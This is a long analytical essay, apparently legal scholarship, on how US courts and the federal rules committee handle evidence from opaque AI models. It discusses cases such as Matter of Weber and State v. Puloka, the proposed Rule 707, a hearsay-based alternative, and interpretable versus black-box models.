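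She can still explain her own opinion. Her data are the test results, and her conclusion is that a positive answer is 18 times as probable for a patient with pneumonia as for a healthy one (0.90 divided by 0.05). The other side can challenge every step, for example by arguing that the five hospitals were unusual. The second premise is true of the network, but that does not mean the expert has left an analytical gap. The argument seems to work only because "data" means the patient's X-ray in one premise and can mean the test results in the other. The perfume tester in *Kumho* could likewise rely on a record of correct identifications without explaining how he recognizes a scent.

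The lack of an explanation is still a disadvantage. Suppose the patient has a pacemaker, which casts a shadow on the X-ray. A radiologist could say whether she had mistaken the shadow for disease. The expert on the network can only report how it performed on patients with pacemakers, and only if someone recorded which patients had them. The expert's opinion therefore becomes weaker the more the case differs from those tested.

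Her position is also weaker than an epidemiologist's in one respect. An epidemiologist studying Bendectin knows which drug she is investigating and can list other possible causes of birth defects, while someone testing an opaque network may have to guess what it is responding to. Her evidence can meet the first premise, but she needs results from more varied tests, not just a single accuracy figure.

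### Weber: a damages figure checked with a chatbot

So far, the experts who have used AI in court cases have mostly known much less about it than this imaginary witness. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), heard in a New York Surrogate's Court, which deals with estates and trusts, a beneficiary complained that the trustee, his aunt, had kept a property in the Bahamas too long. His expert estimated what the trust would have earned by selling the property and investing the money in a Vanguard fund, and cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot.

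*AI as a Valuation Helper* (Mireles, 2024) reproduces the court's discussion of an expert who could not remember what he had asked Copilot, name the sources it had used or explain how it worked. The judge put the same question about a $250,000 investment to Copilot on three court computers and received $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, as the judge acknowledged, but he thought any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. The expert insisted that such tools were generally accepted in his field but could not name a publication that supported him.

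This part of the ruling rested more on missing validation than on opacity. The court found no evidence in the record that Copilot was reliable, either generally or for this calculation. It contrasted the case with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court had approved TrueAllele after a full hearing with testimony about the program's mathematics and peer-reviewed articles. The chatbot also had little effect on the outcome, because the court had other objections to the expert's damages estimate. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the court found the estimate unreliable and speculative.

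A spreadsheet would have shown whether the figure was right, but an explanation of how Copilot works would not have. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, makes this point and treats the decision as an example of experts' ordinary duty to "show their work". The post also criticizes the judge for asking Copilot whether it was accurate, calling this "a bit of a parlor trick". The criticism is fair, because a chatbot's description of its own reliability is itself of unknown reliability.

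The judge went further than the case required, holding that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that it should go through a Frye hearing before a court admits it. His definition of AI covers any "computational mechanism to simulate human intelligence", which could include much ordinary software.

### Puloka: pixels that the camera did not record

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man on trial in Washington State for killing three people claimed self-defense. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the defense wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with Topaz Video AI. The filmmaker who sharpened it did not know what videos the developers had used to train the software. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he could not say whether forensic video analysts used the software, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

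The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the AI software, Topaz, had multiplied the number of pixels by about sixteen and changed the shapes and colours of objects. Accepted enlargement methods also add pixels. The traditional "nearest neighbour" method gives each new pixel the value of the closest recorded one, and another analyst can repeat the calculation exactly. Topaz instead adds detail based on patterns in other videos, so a sharp edge in the result may not have existed in the scene.

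Resch cites a 2024 mathematical study, which found that perfect realism in such software requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. To see how a factor of two can arise, suppose a blurred pixel was equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). Painting it grey (0.5) always gives a squared error of 0.25. But if the original scene contained no grey, a realistic picture must show the pixel as black or white. That guess will be wrong half the time, with a squared error of 1, so the average squared error is 0.5.

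The judge excluded the enhanced video. As Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains, the technique was novel, so the defense had to prove that the relevant community accepted it. The judge held that this community was forensic video analysts, not filmmakers, and found that they had not peer-reviewed the method, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it. He also found that the video used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" should be there and risked confusing the jury. The jury saw the original footage and convicted the defendant.

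The court gave opacity as one reason for excluding the video, but the lack of acceptance and validation was enough to exclude it under Frye. Publishing the software's code would not have made the added details true. A validation study could have tested those details without examining how the software worked, by filming a scene in high resolution, blurring the recording, sharpening it with Topaz and comparing the result with the original. The defense offered no such study. If one had shown that the added details were usually right, the court would have had to decide the harder question of whether opacity alone justified exclusion.

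### Experts who use chatbots

Most rulings since then concern experts who used a chatbot to prepare a report. Greenberg Traurig's 2025 survey covers three of the cases below. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) and NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) each cover one more.

| Case | What the AI did | Ruling | What decided it |
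|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025) | Helped a professor draft a declaration that cited two articles that do not exist | Declaration excluded | False citations |
| *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (April 2025) | Confirmed an expert's completed findings | Opinion admitted | The expert's own experience |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (May 2025) | Formatted citations and got one wrong | One paragraph struck | A false citation |
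| Valsartan litigation (September 2025) | Supplied non-existent sources for a toxicology report | Opinion admitted | An otherwise reliable method |
| *LeDoux v. Outliers* (August 2026) | Supplied non-existent articles for an expert's report | Report excluded | False citations |

Opacity decided none of these cases. Anyone can discover a false citation by looking for the article, without knowing how a chatbot invented it.

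The rulings conflict over what a false citation proves. In the Valsartan case, the plaintiff's lawyers argued that ten faulty references mostly supported background facts. The defendants replied that the expert had copied wording from the fake sources and had at first testified that they existed. The special master, a retired appeals judge, allowed the opinion and left the false citations to cross-examination. The judge in *LeDoux* held that false citations made the expert's opinions unreliable under Rule 702, then dismissed the case because the plaintiff had too little other evidence. The special master's approach fits the analytical gap test better when the false sources are incidental to the argument, because the reasoning from data to conclusion stays intact without them. Removing them leaves a gap in that reasoning if the conclusion depends on them.

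*Ferlito* shows that a court may need to decide little about the AI itself. A man injured when the head of an axe came off claimed that its design was defective. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) reports that his expert used ChatGPT to confirm a safer design. The expert had already written his report from decades of experience, so the court could admit his opinion without finding that ChatGPT's output reflected any knowledge of axes. In *Weber*, the expert also used a chatbot only to check his opinion, but the court rejected that opinion.

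The most widely reported case of 2026 was a Texas lawsuit over a 2020 explosion that killed three people at a Houston factory. The plaintiffs blamed 3M for failing to service the factory's gas detectors properly. Koebler's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (2026) revealed that 3M's expert had asked ChatGPT to write a report showing that the company was not at fault. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT had written more than 80 percent of the report.

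3M tried to disqualify its own expert, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), but the plaintiffs called him to the stand to explain his use of AI. Irish Legal News reported that the jury awarded $61 million and found 3M 30 percent liable. The case became a dispute over the expert's credibility, so it offers no precedent on whether a court should admit an opaque model's output. The expert's 350 pages of ChatGPT conversations also documented his process in unusual detail, so opacity was not the problem. They showed that he had started from the conclusion his client wanted.

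A copyright dispute in California comes closer to the imaginary pneumonia case. An expert for a group of authors used a language model to help determine whether an AI system had memorized their works and styles. The system's developer wanted the opinion excluded. In August 2026 the authors argued that the use of a language model was no reason to exclude it, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026). A judge in such a case could ask for the model's error rate on passages that people had already classified. No party offered that kind of evidence in the cases from *Weber* to *LeDoux*, so those rulings don't decide what should happen when an opaque model has passed good tests.

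### The advice to federal judges

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published in December 2025, includes a chapter on AI, Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When they drafted it, Baker and Hobart knew of no court that had applied the Daubert factors to AI. Courts had applied those factors to DNA software, and Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* treats those rulings as a preview of disputes over AI. Baker and Hobart do not expect one leading case to settle the matter, because each application has its own data, purpose and design, so they give judges questions to ask.

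Some of the questions concern what an accuracy figure means. According to the chapter, the FBI's face recognition system has a match rate of 86 percent when it compares a picture with at least fifty possible matches from state licence databases, but that rate would not carry over to another country's population. The figure is easy to misread even for the population tested. If it means that the right person appears somewhere in a list of fifty in 86 percent of searches, a candidate chosen at random from the list has a 1.7 percent chance of being the right person.

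Baker and Hobart also identify predictions that are hard to validate. A doctor can often find out whether a tumour was present. But if a court jails someone because a program predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can observe what he would have done if released, and prison may change his later behaviour. Explanation matters more for such a program because its record of right and wrong answers is incomplete.

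Whether the questions separate opaque models from those that rely on spurious features depends on which ones a judge asks:

| What the chapter tells judges to ask | What a bad answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Could a protective order let the court hear proprietary details? | Secrecy |
| Is the system transparent about its factors and how it weighs them? | Opacity |
| Did the developers design and test it for this purpose? | Poor fit |
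| Does anyone keep measuring its false positives and false negatives? | Missing validation |
| Might a neural network rely on factors its designers did not intend? | A spurious feature |
| Can anyone identify those factors? | Opacity, or too little testing |

The last two questions come closest to making the distinction. The chapter calls such factors "inapt", but it uses the word for several faults, including spurious features, features the Constitution forbids, and suitable features that receive too much weight. A test at another hospital can expose a spurious feature, but it cannot show a judge which features the law forbids.

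The chapter's main example concerns a spurious feature. Stanford researchers had built a model to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and Zech and colleagues found that it gave higher scores to X-rays taken with portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. Baker and Hobart describe the link between portable machines and tuberculosis as correlational rather than causal, but a shadow on the lung does not cause tuberculosis either. The more important difference is that the disease produces the shadow wherever the X-ray is taken, whereas the link with portable machines depends on how a particular hospital works.

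Baker and Hobart credit informal peer review with the discovery, and find it hard to imagine a credible review without access to the algorithm, its weights and its data. Access to the data helps because it can reveal that most of the sick patients came from one hospital. The weights are less important, since neither Pfungst nor Zech and colleagues relied mainly on looking inside the predictor.

A judge who treated the chapter as a checklist could therefore favour the wrong model. The rule that ranked patients' risk of pneumonia only by hospital system would do better on the questions about transparency than a neural network that stayed accurate across many hospitals. Baker and Hobart encourage courts to "look under the hood" and suggest being sceptical of a party that cannot answer the questions satisfactorily, but they do not say which unanswered questions matter most. Lawyers may exploit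 this omission. Nick Dellefave, a litigator who summarized the chapter for other practitioners, advises opponents of AI evidence to demand the factors and their weights, and to attack any peer review that did not include the code and the data.

Judges could more easily tell the two faults apart if they asked whether anyone had altered only the suspected feature to see if the answer changed. For the tuberculosis model, someone could X-ray the same patients with both portable and fixed machines and compare the scores.

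## The proposed US federal rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so a party may be able to avoid it by presenting a model's output without an expert. In the hypothetical malpractice case about the chest X-ray, a radiologist who relied on the neural network's answer would have to convince the judge that the network was reliable. But a clerk who ran the X-ray through the network and submitted the printout would not be giving an expert opinion, so Rule 702 might not apply.

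The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has studied AI for three years. Its May 2026 report (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) described two ways a party could offer AI output without an expert who can explain it. The party can offer the output directly, with a certificate that the computer record is authentic, or it can call a witness who merely "pressed the button" on, for example, a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Either way, the evidence would face less scrutiny than if the party had called an expert who understood the system.

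The committee's proposed remedy, Rule 707, would apply Rule 702's requirements to the output itself. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's example was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The committee decided against amending Rule 702, partly because it had been amended so recently and partly because it covers experts of every kind. Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee published one version for comment in August 2025 and wrote another in May 2026.

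### The two versions

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same opinion from a witness | The same, but only for a product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Test | Rule 702(a) to (d), by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out in full |
| Expert to prove reliability | No provision | Ordinarily required; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
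| Notice to the other side | No provision | Required, in reasonable time to respond |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |
| Definition of the technology | None | Taken from a federal statute of 2020 |

The redraft keeps the same four requirements. Its important change is the clause on experts, under which a party must ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the ...". The expert persuades the judge before the trial, and the party may then show the jury the output without expert testimony, so the clause is consistent with a rule about evidence offered without an expert.

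The committee saw a danger in this arrangement because a program cannot be cross-examined in front of jurors as a human expert can. The other side could still present contrary studies, call its own expert or show that the program had given inconsistent answers. The committee also advises judges to consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. A simpler safeguard, which the redraft does not include, would be to let the other side question, in front of the jury, the expert who vouched for the program.

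The new definition narrows the rule less than it appears to. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That includes a thermostat, although the rule would seldom apply to one because few thermostat readings would count as expert testimony. The definition could also cover a program that adds up an offender's Static-99 score, even though such a program learns nothing from data when it runs. The redraft also drops the exemption for simple instruments. Judicial notice, which lets a judge accept a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute, might replace the exemption for a thermometer, but probably not for a newer device whose accuracy people dispute.

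### When nobody can explain the process

In a draft note attached to the redraft, the committee lists four reasons why AI output may be unreliable: using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend, errors or omissions in the analysis, inaccurate or biased data and formulas, and opacity, meaning a process that people cannot interpret. The committee does not list spurious features separately, although they could come under biased data.

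The note then deals with opaque systems directly. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should "in most cases" find that the party offering it has not proved the method reliable. The committee holds such a system to the standard that its 2000 note set for witnesses who rely on experience. But it allows the party to overcome the problem by showing two things:

- how the machine was trained, which an expert must explain;
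- that the process has a low rate of error, which validation studies can establish.

Nearly every large neural network would start with the presumption against it because nobody can follow its calculation, so admissibility would usually depend on its training and error rate. Rule 702 and its earlier notes leave open whether a good track record can make up for a missing explanation. In the draft note, the committee concludes that it can, but the party offering the evidence has to prove the track record.

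After the public comments, the committee made this exception harder to use by adding the words "through an expert" to the note. The earlier version, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) reported in December, did not include them. The added words are hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the note, where the committee accepts that a party might occasionally satisfy the rule without any expert, by means of "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". A party with an opaque model and excellent published studies, but no expert, could reasonably rely on that passage. The other side could reasonably reply that the later passage deals specifically with opaque models and calls for an expert.

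The clause on experts is similarly ambiguous. It might let an expert explain how a system "reliably produced the evidence" by describing its training and test results, as the expert on the pneumonia network could, or it might require her to explain the calculation that led from this X-ray to this answer. Nobody could give the second explanation for an opaque network, so requiring it would make the note's exception pointless. The committee must therefore have meant the first, at least for opaque systems, but a judge could easily read the clause the other way.

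The committee's explanation of why some systems are opaque could also mislead. According to the note, they are opaque because "the machine has developed the ability to program itself". But a network's parameters are set by a training program that people wrote, and so are those of many simple formulas. For example, a computer can choose the best number of points for each item on a ten-item scale, and the scale is still easy to follow. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues was opaque because it had millions of parameters, not because a computer had set them. A judge who took the note literally might presume that no model that learns from data can be explained.

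The committee also does not say what counts as a low error rate, or which errors to count. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches only 1 in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people. If the police compare a suspect's picture with a million licence photographs, they should expect about ten false matches and at most one correct one, assuming one photograph per person. If the button-pressing witness reports one of those matches at random, it is probably wrong, so the judge needs the error rate for the whole search rather than for each pair.

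### The five considerations, tried on two models

The note lists five factors that a judge will usually consider. They can be applied to the two hypothetical pneumonia models, A and B. Model A, which responds only to one hospital's metal marker, was right in 90 percent of the test scans. Model B, which responds to the lungs, is right in 85 percent of scans anywhere. In this example, both are neural networks whose answers nobody can explain.

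The presumption against inexplicable systems applies equally to both models. The exception favours A, which had the lower error rate in the ordinary test. The note can help a judge prefer the sound model only if the five considerations reverse that result.

The judge should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case. This could expose A, but only if the judge asks how the diagnoses were divided between the hospitals. The training sets that Zech and colleagues assembled all had the same mix of sources and the same overall rate of pneumonia, so a judge who checked only those figures would have found them equally representative.

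**Validation in similar circumstances** is the most useful of the five, because model A's accuracy falls to about 50 percent at hospitals where the marker is unrelated to the disease. If the patient comes from such a hospital and the party has tested both models there, the results will clearly favor B.

The result is less obvious if the patient comes from the hospital with the marker. Suppose that 90 percent of the patients X-rayed there have pneumonia. Every scan carries the marker, so A always outputs "pneumonia" and is right 90 percent of the time in exactly the circumstances of the case. But it also flags every healthy patient, so its positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether this patient is ill. If B detects 85 percent of the sick patients and wrongly flags 15 percent of the healthy ones, its positive result has a likelihood ratio of 5.7. B is right less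 often than A at this hospital, but only B provides any evidence. A judge who asked for "a low rate of error" would choose A, even though its false positive rate of 100 percent would be reason to reject it.

The judge should find out what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. This consideration would have counted against the chatbot in *Matter of Weber*, whose answers varied. It does not distinguish A from B, because both can give the same answer to the same scan every time, and a metal marker is an especially consistent cue.

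**Independent evaluation.** The judge should ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side and outside evaluators have access to it, for example through research licences. Independence alone is not enough, because a university that retested A on more scans from the same hospitals would report the same 90 percent. Access is more valuable because an evaluator who can run the model can alter the marker and see whether the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did. The note would be more useful if it told judges to ask what the evaluators had tried.

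The judge should consider whether the opponent has received enough information about "how and why the process works", including what a human expert would have to disclose. If that information means an account of the calculation, B does no better than A. If it means the training data and test results, the opponent's expert could notice that most of the sick patients came from one hospital.

So a judge can use the list to identify the right model, but mainly by checking for validation in similar circumstances, and only if the judge asks for separate error rates and tests at other hospitals.

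### What the commenters wanted

The committee held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the papers for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers as sceptical. The second hearing brought the most extensive opposition to that point. But Overley, in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It* (2026), thought the criticism was constructive and might even improve the rule's chances.

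Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation objected in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the term would cover technology unrelated to AI, despite the exemption for simple instruments. The committee accepted this criticism when it changed the term, but its new definition is still broad.

The foundation also warned that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, because a party that had never thought of offering AI output without an expert might treat Rule 707 as permission to do so. The committee replied in the new note that it did not intend to encourage such evidence, and that a party would ordinarily find it impossible to meet the requirements without an expert. The second point answers the objection better, because a party that needs an expert to meet the requirements can save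 little of the money that would tempt it to leave the expert out.

A few commenters argued that the rule was premature because there was no problem to solve. Written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) circulated for the 15 January hearing reported no known case in which a party had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Bar Association considered the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). However, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

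The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there is no problem. A judge does not have to rule on reliability unless the other side objects, and a defense lawyer who does not know that Rule 702 might apply to a police officer's printout may never object. The rule also covers more than generative AI. The committee gives the example of facial recognition, an older kind of system that police forces already use. Still, the commenters who called the rule premature have a good point about its wording, because rule-makers who have seen few disputes will find it hard to predict which definitions and exemptions will work.

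Commenters also disagreed about whether to borrow the tests in Rule 702. Some wanted criteria written for machines, and the same written testimony objected to applying "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms. The terms are hard to translate. An expert's "facts or data" might mean the X-ray in the case, the training set or the test results, and each reading would lead to a different inquiry. But the committee pointed out that under separate criteria, the same output would have to pass one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. A party could then choose the easier test. The redraft keeps the Rule 702 criteria and leaves it to the note to explain how they apply to models.

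Among people who agreed that AI evidence needs screening, some thought a judge should never admit it unless an expert had vouched for it. Others considered this too strict, because unbiased validation tests could prove reliability and future systems might be able to validate themselves. Self-validation is a weak reason, because relying on it would repeat the mistake of asking Copilot about its own reliability in *Weber*. Validation tests are a stronger reason, but someone must still determine whether the test cases resembled the present one, and a judge is rarely qualified to do that alone. The committee's compromise of having an expert in all but exceptional cases addresses this difficulty fairly well.

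The rule would affect both sides in criminal trials. Prosecutors are the most likely to offer face matches and similar output through police witnesses, and the ACLU was concerned about such cases. Defendants would also have to comply. If the defense in *State v. Puloka* had offered its sharpened video in a federal court under the proposed Rule 707, through the filmmaker alone and without presenting him as an expert, it would have had to prove that the software was reliable. The committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department casting the only vote against. Both the department and the federal public defenders sent the committee letters before its meeting a year later.

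### Bellin's alternative: treat the output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, agrees there is a gap but would close it differently. In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that existing rules adequately handle experts who use AI, but that no rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

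If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually exclude the statement. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. The rule has many exceptions, such as one for routine business records. The American rule covers only statements by people, and Bellin proposes extending it to statements by AI. The exceptions would then help courts decide which AI statements to admit.

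The committee had considered hearsay and thought it a poor fit, because cross-examination is the solution to hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. This objection is not decisive, because the hearsay rule also applies to statements by people who have died and can't be cross-examined either. It excludes some of those statements and admits others made in circumstances that suggest they are trustworthy. The committee also borrows from hearsay law in the redraft's note, where it suggests that a party could attack AI output by showing earlier inconsistencies, much as it could attack an absent speaker.

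Bellin's proposal deals with the clearest abuse without requiring a judge to study the technology. An officer, for example, could not repeat ChatGPT's accusation unless a hearsay exception applied. A party with better evidence could call an expert, who may rely on some kinds of inadmissible hearsay but would have to satisfy Rule 702.

The hearsay exceptions pose a difficulty because courts developed them for human speakers. A hospital's computer might routinely store a pneumonia score for every patient. If the business records exception applied to AI unchanged, models A and B could both qualify, unless the other side showed that the record was untrustworthy. Regular record-keeping gives some protection against lies and lapses of memory, but it doesn't stop a network from responding to a metal marker. If the party calls an expert instead, the judge has to decide under Rule 702 whether good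 test results make up for a missing explanation. Applying the hearsay rule to AI would raise that question in more cases without resolving it.

### Where the proposal stands

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to publish the redraft for comment. It agreed that the changes were large enough to require another round of comments if the rule went forward. But it wanted specialists in AI and law to examine the text in the autumn and help it decide whether any rule was needed. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee that supervises the judiciary's rule-making, had suggested the delay. Proskauer's timeline records no action on the rule in June.

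The autumn meeting took place in Boston on 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, shows that the need for Rule 707 was one of the meeting's topics. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes the opening panel, which dealt with deepfakes. Deepfakes raise a separate problem of authenticity, for which the committee has drafted another rule. Coverage of the meeting does not make clear what, if anything, the committee decided about Rule 707.

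The rule's prospects look poor. Bellin's abstract, posted on the day of the meeting, treats the 2025 version as a proposal that did not survive public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving their work on AI rules. A revived rule would need a new comment period, then approval by the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, followed by a period for Congress to object. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

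Federal judges will therefore have to handle the gap under the existing rules for some time. They can require an expert for output equivalent to an expert opinion, and some lawyers think Rule 702 already allows this. The draft note has no legal force, but a lawyer can still use its five considerations as questions for the other side.

According to Bellin, the states have not agreed on a solution either. In *Weber*, a New York Surrogate's Court judge required a Frye hearing for AI-generated evidence. That requirement would apply to output offered with or without an expert, but other New York courts do not have to follow the ruling.

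## Whether explaining a model makes it more reliable

Under the committee's draft note, courts would presume that a system nobody can explain is unreliable, but a party could overcome the presumption with good test results. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, favour a stricter rule. They argue that criminal courts should presume in favour of models that people can understand, because these are as accurate as other models on most of the data the courts use, and people can find the models' mistakes. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, take a more lenient view, arguing that an expert can have good reasons to believe the output of a forensic AI system that nobody can explain.

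Both sides want thorough testing. Durán and colleagues accept that a full explanation would be a further reason to believe an output, but they deny that it is necessary. Whether they are right depends largely on whether explanations reveal errors that tests miss.

### A three-line rule against COMPAS

Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, call an interpretable model a "glass box", meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation behind each output. A published model is not interpretable if its formula is too complicated to follow. A company could also show how it calculated one prediction but withhold the full model, leaving outsiders unable to test it.

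Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the formula secret and claims that it relies on up to 137 inputs. Garrett and Rudin compare it with a rule that a machine-learning program derived from past cases. The rule predicts that a person will be rearrested within two years if at least one of these is true:

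- the person has more than three prior crimes;
- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior crimes.

For everyone else, it predicts no rearrest. Garrett and Rudin report that simple models like this one predict as well as COMPAS. One of the studies they cite, Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), used the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS predicted correctly for 65.4 percent of them, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right 66.8 percent of the time. COMPAS's secret formula was therefore no more accurate than the simple one, but both were wrong about a third of the time. Being easy to read does not make the simple formula accurate enough to justify jailing someone.

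COMPAS is also hard to use as a test of whether opaque models are more accurate, because it is secret and outsiders cannot tell whether it is complicated as well. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin provide better evidence. They compared interpretable models of reoffending with the most powerful black-box methods and found the two equally accurate for many applications. Rudin co-wrote much of the research on this point, though Dressel and Farid reached a similar result independently.

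A plausible reason for the result is that rearrest depends partly on chance events that don't appear in any file. When an outcome is this noisy, many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. D'Amour and colleagues treated this abundance of models as a danger, because models with equal test scores can behave differently elsewhere. Here it also helps, because a developer can pick a model that people can check.

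Suppose a clerk records four prior crimes for a 30-year-old who has three. The error changes the rule's prediction from no rearrest to rearrest, and a defense lawyer with the rule and the criminal record can see this. A lawyer who found the same error in a COMPAS file would not know whether it had affected the score. Such errors are common. Virginia's sentencing commission found that its case data lacked the type of drug in 49 percent of drug cases and the value of the stolen goods in 68 percent of larceny cases.

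Reading a rule helps less when the fault lies in what the rule learned to predict. This rule predicts rearrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Its three lines don't show how far rearrest differs from reoffending.

### Images, speech and text

Garrett and Rudin limit their claim about accuracy to data that fits into a table, such as criminal histories and ages, where they find no advantage in complex models. For images, sound and large bodies of text, they accept that neural networks are currently the best technique. Much of the AI evidence courts are likely to see is of this second kind, including matched faces, matched voices and medical scans.

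Garrett and Rudin reply that designers can make a neural network for images partly interpretable. In *This Looks Like That*, Chaofan Chen and colleagues (2019) trained networks to identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. A user can see, for example, that a network chose "red-bellied woodpecker" because the bird's bright red cap resembled the cap in a training photograph. Garrett and Rudin say that this kind of network was as accurate as its black-box counterparts. In the study, single networks were up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate, and the researchers made up the difference by combining several, which gives a person more comparisons to follow.

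A neural network calculates how similar two image patches are, and nobody can follow that part of the calculation. If such a network matched a patch of lung to a patch in an earlier X-ray, a doctor could see both patches but couldn't tell whether they matched because of the disease or because the same machine took both pictures.

Testing can find serious faults in opaque models, as it did in face recognition. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that they misidentified Black faces up to a hundred times more often than white ones. Garrett and Rudin rightly cite this as a reason for concern about black boxes, but NIST found the problem without following any algorithm's calculation. It compared outputs with known identities, though it had to think of dividing the results by race.

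The case for a presumption in favour of interpretable models is strong for tabular data and weaker for images. No interpretable model can yet do what a large language model does, so for text the presumption would often leave the court without any model evidence. A judge could still apply it by asking whether the party has tried an interpretable model on the same cases. If a three-line rule predicts as accurately as the opaque program, the party has no good reason to offer the program. If the interpretable model misses 15 percent of tumours and the opaque one misses 5 percent, the judge can weigh the lower miss rate against the loss of understanding.

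### Reasons to believe an output nobody can explain

Under computational reliabilism, which Durán (2025) sets out in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. Nobody can observe reliability directly, so users have to look for what Durán calls reliability indicators. He sorts these into three types, which he and colleagues apply to forensic comparison of faces and voices.

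| Type of indicator | What it includes | In face or voice comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, calibration, representative data, repeated runs, careful software development, tests on varied data | Tests on recordings like those in the case |
| Scientific practice | Support from accepted knowledge and theory | Faces and voices are known to identify people |
| Social construction of reliability | Peer review, standards, certification, debate among experts | Growing scientific agreement; trained and certified practitioners |

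They expect experts to rely mainly on technical and scientific indicators, and judges and jurors to rely mainly on social ones, which are easier to check. Three of Daubert's factors (peer review, standards and general acceptance) are social indicators.

In a typical case, an expert has a picture from a security camera and a photograph of the suspect. The expert does not simply report that a neural network found them similar:

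1. The network compares the two pictures and gives a similarity score.
2. The expert collects other pairs of pictures whose identities are known, taken under similar conditions of lighting, pose and resolution.
3. The network scores these pairs too, which shows how often pairs of the same person, and pairs of different people, get a score close to the one in the case.
4. The expert divides the first frequency by the second to get a likelihood ratio.

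Suppose 80 of 1,000 same-person pairs and 2 of 1,000 different-person pairs score close to the case's score, for a likelihood ratio of 40. Suppose also that those pairs were sharp photographs, while the security camera's picture is dim. Among equally dim pictures, the figures might be 60 and 12, for a ratio of 5. The network and its score are the same in both calculations, which differ only in the expert's choice of comparison pictures.

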